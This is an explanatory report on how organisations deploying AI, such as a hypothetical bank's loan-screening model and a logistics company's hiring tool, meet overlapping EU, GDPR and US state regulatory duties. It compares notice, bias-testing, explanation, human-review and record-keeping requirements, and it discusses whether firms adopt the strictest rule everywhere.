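# When deployers must satisfy several divergent AI standards at once

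## What does it mean to be under several AI standards at once?

An organisation that uses artificial intelligence usually faces several sets of requirements for the same system. Laws on AI, privacy and discrimination may all apply, along with guidance from its industry's regulator, technical standards and customer contracts. Different bodies wrote these requirements at different times and for different purposes, so they overlap but differ. Privacy lawyers, security auditors and bank supervisors met this problem earlier, and most of what is known about its effects comes from their fields.

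An imaginary American bank with $50 billion in assets buys a model to screen loan applicants in Massachusetts and the Netherlands. The Federal Reserve, its supervisor, examines how the bank controls the risk that the model is wrong. The Dutch data protection authority can ask what legal ground the bank has for handling applicants' personal data. The Massachusetts attorney general can sue if the model puts Black or Hispanic applicants at an unjustified disadvantage. An auditor checks every year that the bank still qualifies for its AI management certificate. A retail chain whose store card the bank runs has written its own AI clauses into the contract. The bank therefore has five overseers, meaning parties that check compliance, for one model.

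### Deployer and provider

The bank's role under the EU's AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI, depends on that last fact. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or commissions one, and then places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in the course of professional activity. The model's vendor is therefore the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank had built the model for its own use, it would be both.

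Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used for credit scoring, have heavier duties than deployers. They must manage risks, document the system and put it through a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. A deployer that uses such a system to judge people's creditworthiness must first assess the effect on fundamental rights, according to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

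A deployer can become a provider without meaning to. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways. The bank might put its own trademark on the screening model. It might make a "substantial modification", a change that the vendor's conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Retraining the model on the bank's own loan book could qualify. Or the bank might use a system that was not high-risk, such as a general-purpose assistant licensed for drafting letters, to rank loan applicants.

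In each case the vendor is no longer the system's legal provider, but it must still hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the bank access for testing. However, a vendor owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A bank that repurposed such an assistant would have a provider's duties and might lack the documents it needed to meet them.

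Similarly, under American bank supervision, a bank that buys a model is still responsible for checking it, even if the vendor keeps the code and training data secret.

### What gives each regime its force

A regime here means a set of requirements together with whoever enforces them or certifies compliance. The bank's five overseers do not all have the same kind of power.

Statutes bind everyone they cover, and authorities can fine those who break them. Under the AI Act, fines for the most serious breaches can reach 7% of worldwide turnover. Older statutes matter as much as new ones. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes a July 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest Operations over allegations that it had failed to test its AI underwriting models for disparate impact, which occurs when a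 practice that looks neutral falls harder on one group. One input to Earnest's model was the average loan default rate at the applicant's school, which the office alleged penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest agreed to stop using that input, write policies on its use of AI and report regularly to the office. The state relied on its general consumer protection and fair lending laws. The AI Act's own duties for credit assessment will not apply until 2 December 2027, after an amendment that delayed them by sixteen months, according to the National Law Review.

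Supervisory guidance is less binding. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with the two other federal bank regulators, describes sound practice mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It advises validating models, including purchased ones, normally before first use, and monitoring them afterwards. The document states that it sets no enforceable standard, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. According to a footnote, however, they may still act on breaches of law or "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. So a bank that ignores the guidance takes some risk, though it is hard to tell from the text how much.

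Nobody enforces a voluntary framework. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023. Organisations use its four continuing functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, to identify and handle the risks of their AI systems, and nobody certifies compliance with it. Its influence comes from others choosing to refer to it. For example, Colorado's original AI law accepted it as a basis for a legal defence, until the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026 (Dhiman, 2026, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*).

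ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is also voluntary, but organisations can be certified against it. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI, and lists 38 controls in an annex. Accredited auditors issue the certificates, which typically last three years, with a check each year.

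An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the organisation, and does not show that any particular model is accurate or lawful. Dhiman calls it a "category error" to treat one as proof that a system meets the AI Act. The error is easy to make because the EU does give some standards legal weight. A system that meets an officially listed "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements covered by that standard, but ISO/IEC 42001 certification brings no such presumption.

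Contracts are the least visible source of obligation, and they can turn any of the others into a hard requirement. If the retail chain makes the certificate a condition of its business, the bank can lose the account by losing the certificate, even though the standard is voluntary. Contracts also extend legal obligations to companies that the law does not reach directly. The *Request for Information on Cyber Regulatory Harmonization* (2023), in which the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director sought evidence on overlapping rules, describes how regulated firms pass their obligations on to their cloud suppliers by contract. The bank likewise receives demands from the retailer and passes demands down to its model vendor.

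### Duplication, inconsistency and conflict

The burden that overlapping rules place on a deployer varies a good deal from case to case, as does the remedy, but officials often speak of these rules as one problem. The cyber director's office, for example, asked about "conflicting, mutually exclusive, or inconsistent" rules in a single question.

Duplication means that two regimes require the same thing, so the deployer repeats work without changing what it does. The Federal Reserve's examiners, the certificate auditor and the retailer may each want evidence that the bank tested the screening model's accuracy before launch. This would create little extra work if each accepted the same test report, but considerably more if each sent people to rerun the test. The Office of the National Cyber Director used a stricter concept, redundancy, in which two requirements cover the same systems and the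 government could remove one while every agency still achieved its purpose. Much duplication is not redundant in this sense, because an overseer may have reason to check for itself. Duplication can also multiply penalties. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, reviewed more than 40 laws, standards and guidelines and concluded that one AI decision can violate several of them at once.

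Inconsistency means that the regimes differ in definitions, thresholds, deadlines or formats, though a deployer can satisfy both with extra work. For example, the Federal Reserve's guidance lets a bank judge a model immaterial, and monitor it only lightly, partly because it affects a small portfolio. The AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk whatever the size of the portfolio. A trial of the screening model on a few hundred Dutch borrowers might therefore count as minor in one file and high-risk in the other. The bank can record both classifications and follow the more demanding one. The guidance also excludes generative AI and "agentic" AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), so if the vendor rebuilt its scoring model around a language model, the model would fall outside the guidance but remain under the Act. State attorneys general have urged Congress to move in the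 opposite direction from the banking agencies on this point, as Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

The treatment of disparate impact in the United States belongs under the same heading, though it looks like open disagreement. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission joined other federal agencies in no longer enforcing disparate-impact claims under federal antidiscrimination law (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Massachusetts had penalised Earnest over such claims a year earlier, and California's legislature has since passed a bill to strengthen state enforcement against lending discrimination (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*). A lender can still satisfy everyone by testing for disparate impact, since the federal agencies have only stopped pursuing such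 claims. It would face a conflict only if a federal agency treated a remedy that a state demanded as itself unlawful.

Two regimes conflict only when meeting one means breaching the other. This is rarer than complaints about regulation suggest, so alleged conflicts need checking. Kyrychenko and colleagues, for example, describe a "human oversight paradox", in which rules that demand human control are at odds with the autonomy of AI systems. This is a real difficulty, but it is between a rule and a technology, and it would remain if only one rule existed.

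A better candidate concerns the bank's Dutch applicants. To find out whether the model rejects one ethnic group more often than others, the bank needs to know its applicants' ethnicity. But the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets an organisation keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, and process ethnicity, health and other "special categories" only under narrow exceptions. Non-discrimination law therefore gives the bank a reason to collect and keep data that data protection law gives it a reason to delete or never collect. Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, examined this clash and the AI Act's exception for it. As first enacted, the exception covered only providers of high-risk systems, so the bank, as a deployer, could not use it.

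*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amendment that also postponed the credit-scoring duties, has since extended the exception to deployers, on the reasoning that their actions can cause bias too. The new Article 4a, set out in ai-act-law.eu's *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*, lets the bank process special-category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias likely to harm health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The bank may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must restrict and document access, record why it needed the data, and keep other parties from seeing it. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

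That turns a conflict into an inconsistency, but deletion means the bank may have to gather the data again for a later check. The Federal Reserve's guidance treats outside validation as a normal option, but the ban on access by others appears to rule out giving an outside validator the raw records, so the bank would probably have to run this test in-house. Article 4a is also a permission and creates no duty to look for bias. Even using it well does not settle every question about discrimination. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, warns in *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?* that complying with equality law does not guarantee compliance with data protection law, or the reverse.

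### Three hypotheses about behaviour

How the bank responds to this pressure is an empirical question. Three answers recur in debates about regulation, and we would expect different evidence for each.

Deployers may apply the strictest standard everywhere, meaning the one whose requirements include everything the others require. If so, the bank would give Massachusetts applicants protections that only EU law requires, and its managers would say that one process costs less to run than two. Separate procedures for each market would be evidence against this, as would a decision to stop lending in the stricter market. Uniform practice alone is weak evidence for it, because the vendor may sell only one version. A strictest standard also doesn't always exist, since one regime may require more testing data and another less personal data. Dhiman writes as though firms already "standardize on the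 strictest applicable regime", but the article compares documents and includes no observations of firms.

Or the bank may turn to box-ticking, which scholars call symbolic compliance. It produces the evidence an overseer asks for without changing its practice to match. A sign of this would be policies and assessments piling up while the model's error rates, its approval gaps between groups and the number of launches that reviewers block stay the same. An assessment that leads to changes in the system would suggest the opposite. Earnest's removal of the school default rate was such a change, though it required an attorney general's intervention.

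Crowding out, in which compliance work displaces other work that would have reduced risk more, is the most worrying of the three for safety and the hardest to establish. Evidence for it would be validators spending fewer hours testing the model as questionnaires multiply, and faults that the lost tests would have caught. The hypothesis fails if the compliance budget grows along with the demands, or if a legal duty leads the bank to run a test it would otherwise have skipped. A fall in testing hours does not establish crowding out by itself, because the lost hours may have been of little use. Somebody has to estimate what they would have achieved.

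All three can be true at once. A bank could adopt the most demanding documentation rules in all its markets, then have staff from its model-testing team fill in the documents by rote. But one can also make another less likely, since a bank that runs one strict process everywhere may save enough effort to test its models more.

The cyber director's office put two of these questions to industry in 2023, asking whether firms under inconsistent rules follow the most demanding one, and how often the cost of compliance leads to "meaningful security gaps". Evidence for AI is scarce. The EU's main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, so nobody has observed how deployers respond to them. Dhiman does not measure how much repeated effort a unified approach would save, leaving that to future work. Most of the available evidence therefore comes from privacy law, security certification and financial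 supervision, where the rules are older and researchers have had time to observe what firms do.

Much of that evidence is also limited because it comes from studies of one regime, which cannot by themselves show the effect of having several. If firms with a security certificate suffered as many breaches as firms without one, that would suggest box-ticking under one standard, but it would not show whether a second standard makes things worse, better or no different. Finding out requires comparing firms that answer to different numbers of regimes, or following the same firms before and after another regime arrives. Even these comparisons can mislead, because firms with many overseers tend to be large and to work in risky businesses, and a new regime usually brings new demands as well as a new overseer. If the bank's testing suffers after a sixth regime arrives, the cause may be the amount of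 work, which a single long rulebook would also have imposed. The cleanest comparison would hold the total demands constant and vary only whether they come from one source or several.

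## Which rules apply to one AI hiring tool used in several places?

Hiring is a good case for checking how much AI rules overlap, because legislators in several places have written rules for the same kind of tool. An imaginary private logistics company with 4,000 employees and annual revenue of $900 million recruits in New York City, Colorado, California, Illinois and Germany. Since 2025 it has used one purchased tool in all five places. The tool scores each application from 0 to 100 and ranks the applicants for each vacancy. Recruiters work down the list until they have enough people to interview, so nobody opens most of the lower-ranked applications.

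Seven regimes bear on that ranking. New York City has Local Law 144, passed in 2021, on automated employment decision tools. Colorado has Senate Bill 26-189, which calls such tools "automated decision-making technology". California has two sets of regulations, one from its privacy agency and one from its Civil Rights Council. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act through House Bill 3773. In Germany the company is subject to the GDPR and the EU's AI Act. The company is the deployer throughout, and the vendor is the provider, or "developer" in the American texts. This list leaves out U.S. federal discrimination law and German employment law, which are also relevant.

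### How much the tool has to matter

Illinois has the lowest threshold. Its statute covers any AI that an employer uses in recruitment or hiring, and a company with even one employee in the state counts as an employer. California's civil rights regulations cover any computational process that makes a hiring decision or helps a person make one. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers tools that "materially influence" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome. New York City's threshold is higher. Its rules apply only if the employer relies solely on the tool's score, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

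California's privacy regulations are the hardest to trigger, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). They apply only if the tool substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person who knows how to interpret the output reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Most small businesses are also exempt, but a business with revenue above about $28 million is not.

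Under Annex III of the AI Act, which lists sensitive uses, tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates are high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The GDPR covers every use of applicants' personal data, but Article 22, its rule on automated decisions, applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing.

Suppose the company told its recruiters to read every application before rejecting anyone. If the recruiters met the conditions above, California's privacy duties on automated decisions would no longer apply, and Article 22 probably wouldn't either. New York's law would also stop applying, provided the score no longer outweighed everything else. Colorado and Illinois law, the AI Act and California's civil rights regulations would still cover the tool.

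Colorado may even make it hard to show that the tool did not influence a careful recruiter. Under the latest draft of the state's implementing rules, the attorney general would presume influence whenever the decision-maker reviewed the tool's output and made a decision consistent with it. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that this presumption would apply to a reviewer who reached the same view independently. However, the draft lets an employer rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review.

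Where the applicant lives also matters. Someone in Denver might apply for a remote job attached to the New York office. Colorado's Act protects any job applicant who lives in the state, so the company owes this person a Colorado notice. New York City's audit duty applies because the job belongs to a New York office, but the city's notice duty covers only candidates who live there.

### What applies on which date

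The GDPR has applied since 2018 and New York has enforced its law since July 2023. California's civil rights regulations took effect in October 2025 and the Illinois statute in January 2026. Colorado's Act and California's privacy rules on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027.

Colorado's date needs qualifying because the detailed rules are late and a lawsuit restricts enforcement. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed the Act on 14 May 2026. It replaced a 2024 law that he and the technology industry had wanted to revise. The attorney general must adopt implementing rules by 1 January. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* dates the first formal draft to 11 August, and an interim draft followed on 6 October. After the public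 hearing on 26 October, the privacy group EPIC still referred to "proposed rules". Crenshaw expected the final version only shortly before the start date, so the company has to prepare from a draft.

In April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department joined on its side. The parties agreed to pause enforcement, which a magistrate judge approved in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026). The attorney general may not investigate or prosecute violations of the 2024 law, or of any replacement enacted in the same session. xAI must ask for an injunction within 28 days of the final rules, and the protection covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* showed no such request by mid-November, when the rules were still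 in draft.

If the rules became final on 15 December, xAI would have until 12 January to file, and a ruling could take months more. The order's wording covers all violations by anyone, and Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported it that way. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's disclosure and review duties, so if the company fails to send a disclosure in January, it may never be punished unless the court changes its order. The duties still begin on 1 January, and applicants can still sue under Colorado's older discrimination law.

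Even without the lawsuit, enforcement may start gently. The Act gives a company 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The attorney general's office has also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", though Crenshaw complained that the promise is not binding. The Act sets no fine of its own but treats a violation as a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

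In Germany, the AI Act's main duties are further off. On 8 July 2026, the European Union adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed the rules for Annex III systems, including hiring tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did so partly because the technical standards that providers need were not ready.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out that the Act's existing prohibitions still apply despite the amendment's delays. One of them bans systems that infer emotions in the workplace, and the European Commission's guidelines extend it to recruitment. If the vendor offered an add-on that scored applicants' enthusiasm from video interviews, the company could not use it in Germany now.

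Some deployers may not have to meet the high-risk duties even after December 2027. Article 111 of the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect, until their design changes significantly. This company's tool has been on sale since at least 2025, so the duties may not apply to it until the vendor's next major redesign.

### The duties side by side

The table shows what each regime requires of this company, including conditional duties. The AI Act column assumes that the tool's age does not exempt it.

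| Duty | New York City Local Law 144 | Colorado SB 26-189 | California privacy rules | California civil rights rules | Illinois HB 3773 | GDPR | EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 10 business days before use, to candidates living in the city | Before use; a prominent public notice is enough | At or before data collection, with any right to opt out | None | Required; timing left to state rules | When collecting the data | Tell applicants that a high-risk system is in use |
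| Bias test | Independent audit no more than a year before use | None | None named | None, but testing counts as evidence | None, but discriminatory effects are unlawful | None named | Provider's duty; deployer checks the input data it controls |
| Impact assessment | None | None | By 31 December 2027 for existing uses | None | None | Before processing starts | None for a private employer |
| Explanation | None | Within 30 days of a rejection, without a request | On request, within 45 days | None | None | On request, within one month | On request, no deadline |
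| Human review | None | On request after a rejection, where commercially reasonable | Appeal or opt-out, unless the hiring exception applies | None | None | On request, where the law allows a solely automated decision | Trained people oversee the tool throughout |
| Records | None | Three years after the decision | Risk assessments: five years, or as long as the use lasts if longer | Four years | None in the statute | Register of processing; delete applicant data when no longer needed | Logs for at least six months |
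| Reporting | Publish the audit summary, and keep it up for six months after last use | None | Yearly submission to the agency, first due 1 April 2028 | None | None | Consult the authority if high risk remains | Report serious incidents to the provider and authorities |

A private logistics company hiring drivers does not have to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act, which must describe who the system could harm and what the deployer would do about it. That duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. In Germany, the company must still write a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR, which requires one when significant decisions depend on systematic automated evaluation of people. Article 26 of the AI Act requires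 deployers to use the provider's documentation for this assessment. Colorado's 2024 law would have required an assessment too, but the 2026 Act does not.

The explanation duties differ most in who must act first. In Germany or California, a rejected applicant has to ask for an explanation. Colorado requires the company to write to every rejected applicant, describing the decision, the tool's part in it and the applicant's rights. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), in the draft of 11 August, was much more detailed. The company would have to give the principal reasons for the rejection, and a reference to its "internal standards" would not be enough. If a score was among those reasons, the company would have to reveal the score and the personal data behind it. If the applicant then asked about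 data sources, the company would have to name each one, down to the individual data broker or former employer.

In one of the draft's examples, an employer chooses 10 people to interview from a pool of 87 and must notify the other 77. Under Colorado's Consumer Protection Act, each affected consumer counts as a separate violation, so notifying none of them could in principle cost the employer $1.54 million. The employer already sends those 77 people a notice under federal credit reporting law. That notice would satisfy the draft if the employer added information on the tool and on applicants' rights.

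The company can give only the reasons its vendor can supply. Under Colorado's draft rules, a deployer that cannot explain how the tool influenced a decision would be in breach, and Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concludes that a tool without such reasons would be unusable in Colorado. That seems right, because the Act excuses a deployer when the vendor's information lacks details such as the version number and data sources, but not when the deployer cannot describe the tool's role in the decision.

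An applicant who receives the explanation can ask the company to correct inaccurate data, though the Act does not extend this right to scores or predictions. Someone ranked low because the tool misread a date of employment can have the date fixed, but has to ask for human review to get a different result.

### What each regime means by a bias test

New York's audit is a calculation with a published result. An independent auditor compares how the tool treats men and women, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the city's rules define a group's scoring rate as the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample. The group's impact ratio is then:

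impact ratio = the group's scoring rate ÷ the highest scoring rate of any group

Suppose 1,000 people applied for New York jobs, 600 men and 400 women, and the tool scored 330 of the men (55%) and 170 of the women (42.5%) above the median. The women's impact ratio is 42.5 ÷ 55, or about 0.77. The company must publish that figure on its website, along with the number of applicants and the source of the data. Researchers who looked for such summaries in early 2024 found few.

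Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the company could publish a ratio of 0.77, change nothing and still comply. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign of discrimination, and people often compare New York's ratios with that figure.

The measure also fits this tool badly. Recruiters interview only people near the top of the list, but the audit is based on who scores above the median. If men and women scored above the median at the same rate, the audit would report a perfect ratio of 1, even if men took nearly all of the top 30 places. The audit doesn't cover age or disability either.

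Those omissions matter in California and Illinois, which forbid discriminatory results without prescribing a test. If a rejected applicant sues under California's civil rights regulations, the court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. A New York audit would help the employer defend against a sex discrimination claim but would hardly help against an age discrimination claim. Illinois also bars employers from using postcodes as a proxy for protected characteristics. An impact ratio cannot detect that, so someone has to inspect the tool's inputs.

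The AI Act gives the main testing duty to the vendor. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The deployer must ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. Extending the New York audit to Germany would be difficult because the audit requires each applicant's ethnicity. The company could collect that information only under the narrow exception for correcting bias that the 2026 amendment opened to deployers.

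A company that finds a gap has limited ways to close it. Since 1991 federal law has prohibited employers from adjusting the scores of employment tests by race or sex, so the company could not add points to women's scores. It could drop an input that causes the gap or ask the vendor to retrain the model. In its complaint in the Colorado case, the Justice Department went further, arguing that the 2024 law made deployers monitor for disparities until "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". That argument has less force in Colorado now because the 2026 Act contains no such monitoring duty. But if courts accepted it, employers might become more wary of acting on audit results.

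### When a person has to look

An applicant who ranked 212th out of 400, and whose application nobody opened, has no right to human review in New York City. The company's notice must include instructions for requesting an alternative selection process, but the city's rules do not require the company to provide one.

In Colorado she can ask for the decision to be reconsidered, to the extent commercially reasonable. Under the Act's definition, a trained reviewer with the authority to override the result must consider the relevant primary evidence, have enough information to understand the output and its main factors, and not default to it. Someone would therefore have to read her application. Crenshaw described the Act as requiring only the training and authority. The August draft would make review a staffed and documented process, and according to the law firm Seyfarth the reviewer would have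 to be independent where feasible.

California's privacy rules normally require a business to let people either opt out of an automated decision or appeal it to a person with the authority to overturn it. The business chooses which to offer. An employer can avoid both if it uses the tool solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A ranking based on driving licences and experience might qualify, but probably not if it also predicted how long each applicant would stay. An employer relying on this exception has a reason to test the tool, since it would otherwise be guessing that the conditions hold.

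In Germany, Article 22 of the GDPR applies even if the applicant requests nothing. It generally prohibits significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be such a decision if someone else draws strongly on it. A ranking that determines which applications get opened looks much the same. The company would need to show that automation was necessary for entering into a contract, or obtain explicit consent. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities accept that automation may be necessary when a company receives tens of thousands of applications. Necessity would be hard to argue for 400 applications, and consent from people who need a job is open to challenge.

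Having a person read the applications is therefore safer in Germany, and from December 2027 the AI Act would add an ongoing duty to assign oversight of the tool to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. That duty gives applicants no right to have a person review a rejection. Reviewing only the rejections that applicants complain about would be enough in Colorado, but the company would still breach Article 22 of the GDPR if it had no valid ground for the automated ranking.

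### Counting the duties

In 26 of the table's entries, a regime requires the company itself to carry out the duty named in that row. This excludes the AI Act's entry for bias tests, because the vendor must do the testing and the company only checks the data it feeds in. In the count below, an entry is duplicated if one piece of work would satisfy both it and at least one other entry in the same row, and unique if no other regime requires the company to do something equivalent. Inconsistency and conflict have the meanings given earlier.

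| Duty | Entries | Duplicated | Inconsistent | Unique | In conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias test | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Impact assessment | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Human review | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Records | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reporting | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 5 | 16 | 5 | 0 |

Some of these judgements could go the other way. Colorado, Illinois and the AI Act all require companies to tell applicants that they use an automated tool, and one sentence on the careers page would probably satisfy all three, once Illinois settles its rules. New York, California's privacy agency and the GDPR each require further content, so those notices count as inconsistent. The two impact assessments count as duplicates because California accepts an assessment written for another law if it meets all of California's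 requirements. A stricter reader would call them inconsistent, because a German assessment would need additions before California accepted it.

The records row comes closest to a conflict. Employers in Germany commonly delete a rejected applicant's file after about six months because the GDPR limits how long they can keep personal data. If a Colorado resident applied for a job in Hamburg, Colorado's Act would require three years of records about the same decision, and the GDPR does not treat an American statute as a legal obligation that justifies keeping data. The company can probably comply with both laws, because Colorado requires only the records reasonably necessary to show compliance, and the Act's examples are version identifiers, changelogs and notes of changes made to reduce risk. The company could keep those and a minimal note of the decision, and delete the application.

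Eleven of the 26 entries already apply. Ten more, from Colorado and from California's privacy rules, start to apply on 1 January 2027, though the California assessment and report are due later. The last five, from the AI Act, apply from December 2027, or later if the tool is exempt because of its age.

This employer could meet every duty without breaking another. Its main problem is inconsistency, which accounts for 16 of the 26 entries, and much of that concerns deadlines and who has to ask. If it explained every rejection within 30 days and had a trained person read each application before rejecting anyone, it would go a long way towards satisfying the explanation and review duties everywhere. It would still need a separate, shorter record-keeping schedule for Germany.

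The count is less useful for estimating cost, because it gives a sentence on a website the same weight as an independent audit. It also gives the company no reason to run its most informative test outside New York. No other regime covered here requires the company to compare how the tool scores different groups, though in California and Illinois the company would be liable for a discriminatory result. If it did only what each regime explicitly requires, it could publish an audit in New York and learn nothing about how the same tool treats applicants in Chicago.

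## Do companies simply adopt the strictest rule everywhere?

The logistics company could try to simplify its seven sets of hiring rules by following the strictest one in all five places. Dhiman's article assumed that firms already do this. The strategy works only if one set is in fact the strictest. Even then, a company has a reason to choose it only if applying the strictest rules everywhere costs less than following different rules in each place, or brings some other benefit.

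### When a strictest rule exists

One regime is the strictest if it requires every measure that the others require, so that a deployer who meets it automatically meets the others. *Cost-Based California Effects*, Frankenreiter's 2022 law review article on how one place's rules spread to others, calls such regimes "nested".

Deadlines are the simplest case. Suppose one regime gives a company 72 hours to report a serious incident and another gives it 15 days. A report filed within 72 hours meets both deadlines. But the regime with the shorter deadline may not be stricter about what the report contains. If the 15-day regime also requires an explanation of the cause, which engineers may need a week to find, the company has to file once within 72 hours and again when it knows the cause.

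Neither regime is then the strictest, so the company has to take every measure that either one requires. Most real groups of regimes are like this. Among the seven regimes for the hiring tool, only New York City's requires an independent audit and only Colorado's requires the company to explain a rejection without being asked, so none of the seven includes everything the other six require.

No overseer wrote the combined rules, so nobody has judged whether they are sensible as a whole. Colorado's legislators could weigh the burden of explaining rejections, and New York's the burden of audits, but neither had to consider the two together. A company that applied the combined rules everywhere would explain rejections to applicants in Hamburg without being asked and audit its rankings in Chicago, though no law in either city requires it.

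Sometimes nobody can meet the union at all. Suppose one regime requires a hiring tool to select the same share of men as of women. Another requires it to be equally accurate for both, so it must select the same share of qualified men as of qualified women, and the same share of unqualified men as of unqualified women. Let *q* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified people the tool selects, and *f* the share of unqualified people it selects. Then for each group:

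selection rate = *t* × *q* + *f* × (1 − *q*)

The accuracy rule makes *t* and *f* the same for men and women. Subtracting the women's rate from the men's gives:

difference in selection rates = (*t* − *f*) × (*q* for men − *q* for women)

This gap is zero only if men and women are equally likely to be qualified, or if *t* equals *f*, meaning the tool selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. Suppose 50% of the men and 30% of the women who apply for driving jobs hold the right licence, and the tool selects 80% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified. It then selects 45% of the men and 31% of the women. The company could close that gap only by using different standards for the two groups, which would break the accuracy rule, or by making the tool useless.

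None of the seven hiring regimes requires companies to meet either measure exactly, and a regime that tolerated small differences would leave some room for one version to comply with both. But if two places each required a different one of these measures to be met exactly, the company would have to run a different version in each place instead of adopting the strictest rule everywhere. No version would be lawful for an applicant protected by both regimes, such as someone who lives in one place and applies for a job in the other.

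### The California and Brussels effects

Where a strictest rule exists, companies sometimes follow it even in places where the law doesn't require it. This is usually called the California effect, a term from David Vogel's 1995 book *Trading Up*. California has long set tighter limits on car emissions than the rest of the United States. In the popular version of the story, carmakers found it cheaper to build one clean model than two, so drivers in other states also got cars that met California's limits.

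Vogel's own argument was more political. As Frankenreiter points out, Vogel described how companies already subject to strict rules in one place had a reason to lobby for the same rules elsewhere. The popular version may not fully hold even for cars. In 2020, California's motor vehicle department warned buyers that many manufacturers still made vehicles that met federal limits but not California's.

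The legal scholar Anu Bradford extended the idea to the European Union in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, calling it the Brussels effect. The term now also covers the copying of EU rules by lawmakers, which Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes from companies' own decisions to adopt them.

Bradford set out five conditions for the effect among companies. The market must be so large that companies would rather comply than leave it. The government must have the capacity to write and enforce detailed rules, and those rules must be stringent. They must also apply to "inelastic targets", which cannot move to escape them. For example, a company that moves its headquarters out of Germany cannot take German job applicants with it.

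The fifth condition is "nondivisibility", meaning that the company cannot separate its conduct by market, or would lose money by doing so. Two global companies, for example, cannot merge everywhere except in Europe. Most conduct is easier to divide, so the argument about whether strict rules spread is largely about the cost of keeping two versions.

### When one strict process is cheaper

Suppose a strict regime requires a person to check every automated decision and a lenient one does not. Each check takes six minutes of a reviewer's time and costs $3. The company can check decisions everywhere, or it can run two processes, which would need separate software, procedures and training at a cost of $400,000 a year. It has to pay for checks in the strict market either way, so only the decisions in the lenient market affect the choice. One strict process is cheaper if:

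extra cost per decision × decisions per year in the lenient market < yearly cost of separate versions

The break-even point is $400,000 ÷ $3, or about 133,000 decisions a year. Checking 100,000 lenient-market decisions costs $300,000, so using one process saves $100,000. Checking 200,000 costs $600,000, so running two processes saves $200,000.

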